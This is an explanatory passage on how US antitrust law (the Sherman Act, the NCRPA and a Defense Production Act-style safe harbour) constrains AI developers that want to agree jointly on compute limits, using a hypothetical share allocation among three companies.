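Developers could in principle agree on a common limit without waiting for a law, but in the United States antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output.

Courts judge such agreements by one of two tests. Some, such as price fixing and plain agreements to produce less, are illegal however good the reasons for them. For others, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks the choice of test would decide the case, and that safety arguments would probably not save an agreement judged under the first. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look much worse than joint safety research that let each company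 set its own schedule.

A common baseline is especially awkward because it gives each company a share. Suppose A and B propose to hold total research at 180 units and divide that total in proportion to each company's year 1 use. They may sincerely want to keep A from being penalized for holding back, but two large companies would be limiting their newest competitor to 16.4 units, less than half of what it was using. To work out the shares, they would also have to show each other research figures that rivals normally keep secret.

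Each company is free to slow down alone. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a limit, since American courts protect joint lobbying even when the proposed law would reduce competition. But they risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to stop work until Congress passes the limit. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

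The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the more lenient antitrust test to joint research and limits damages for companies that notify the government. Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. The Act suits a shared project on detecting deceptive models, for example, but it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the project, as a joint compute limit would.

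In his September essay, Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. A new safe harbour would have to let companies

- give their compute records to a government body or an independent accountant,
- agree on what to count, which reference period to use and where to set the limit, and
- reduce or delay training in line with that agreement.

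An exemption from antitrust law should not cover discussions of prices, customers or wages, because companies do not need to discuss these to limit training. The exemption would also remove C's best defence against A and B, so C would need some other protection, such as a reserve for newcomers or a requirement that a regulator approve the shares.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has a procedure that lawmakers could copy. The government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the companies' meetings, and the agreements expire. The government used this procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the 2020 pandemic.

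Even with a safe harbour, a voluntary agreement binds only the companies that join. If A and C sign and B doesn't, B can keep growing while they hold back, and a later law based on recent use would give B a higher limit because it stayed out. A legislature that sets the baseline itself avoids both problems. Companies that obey a statute haven't made an agreement with each other, and B has to obey it too.
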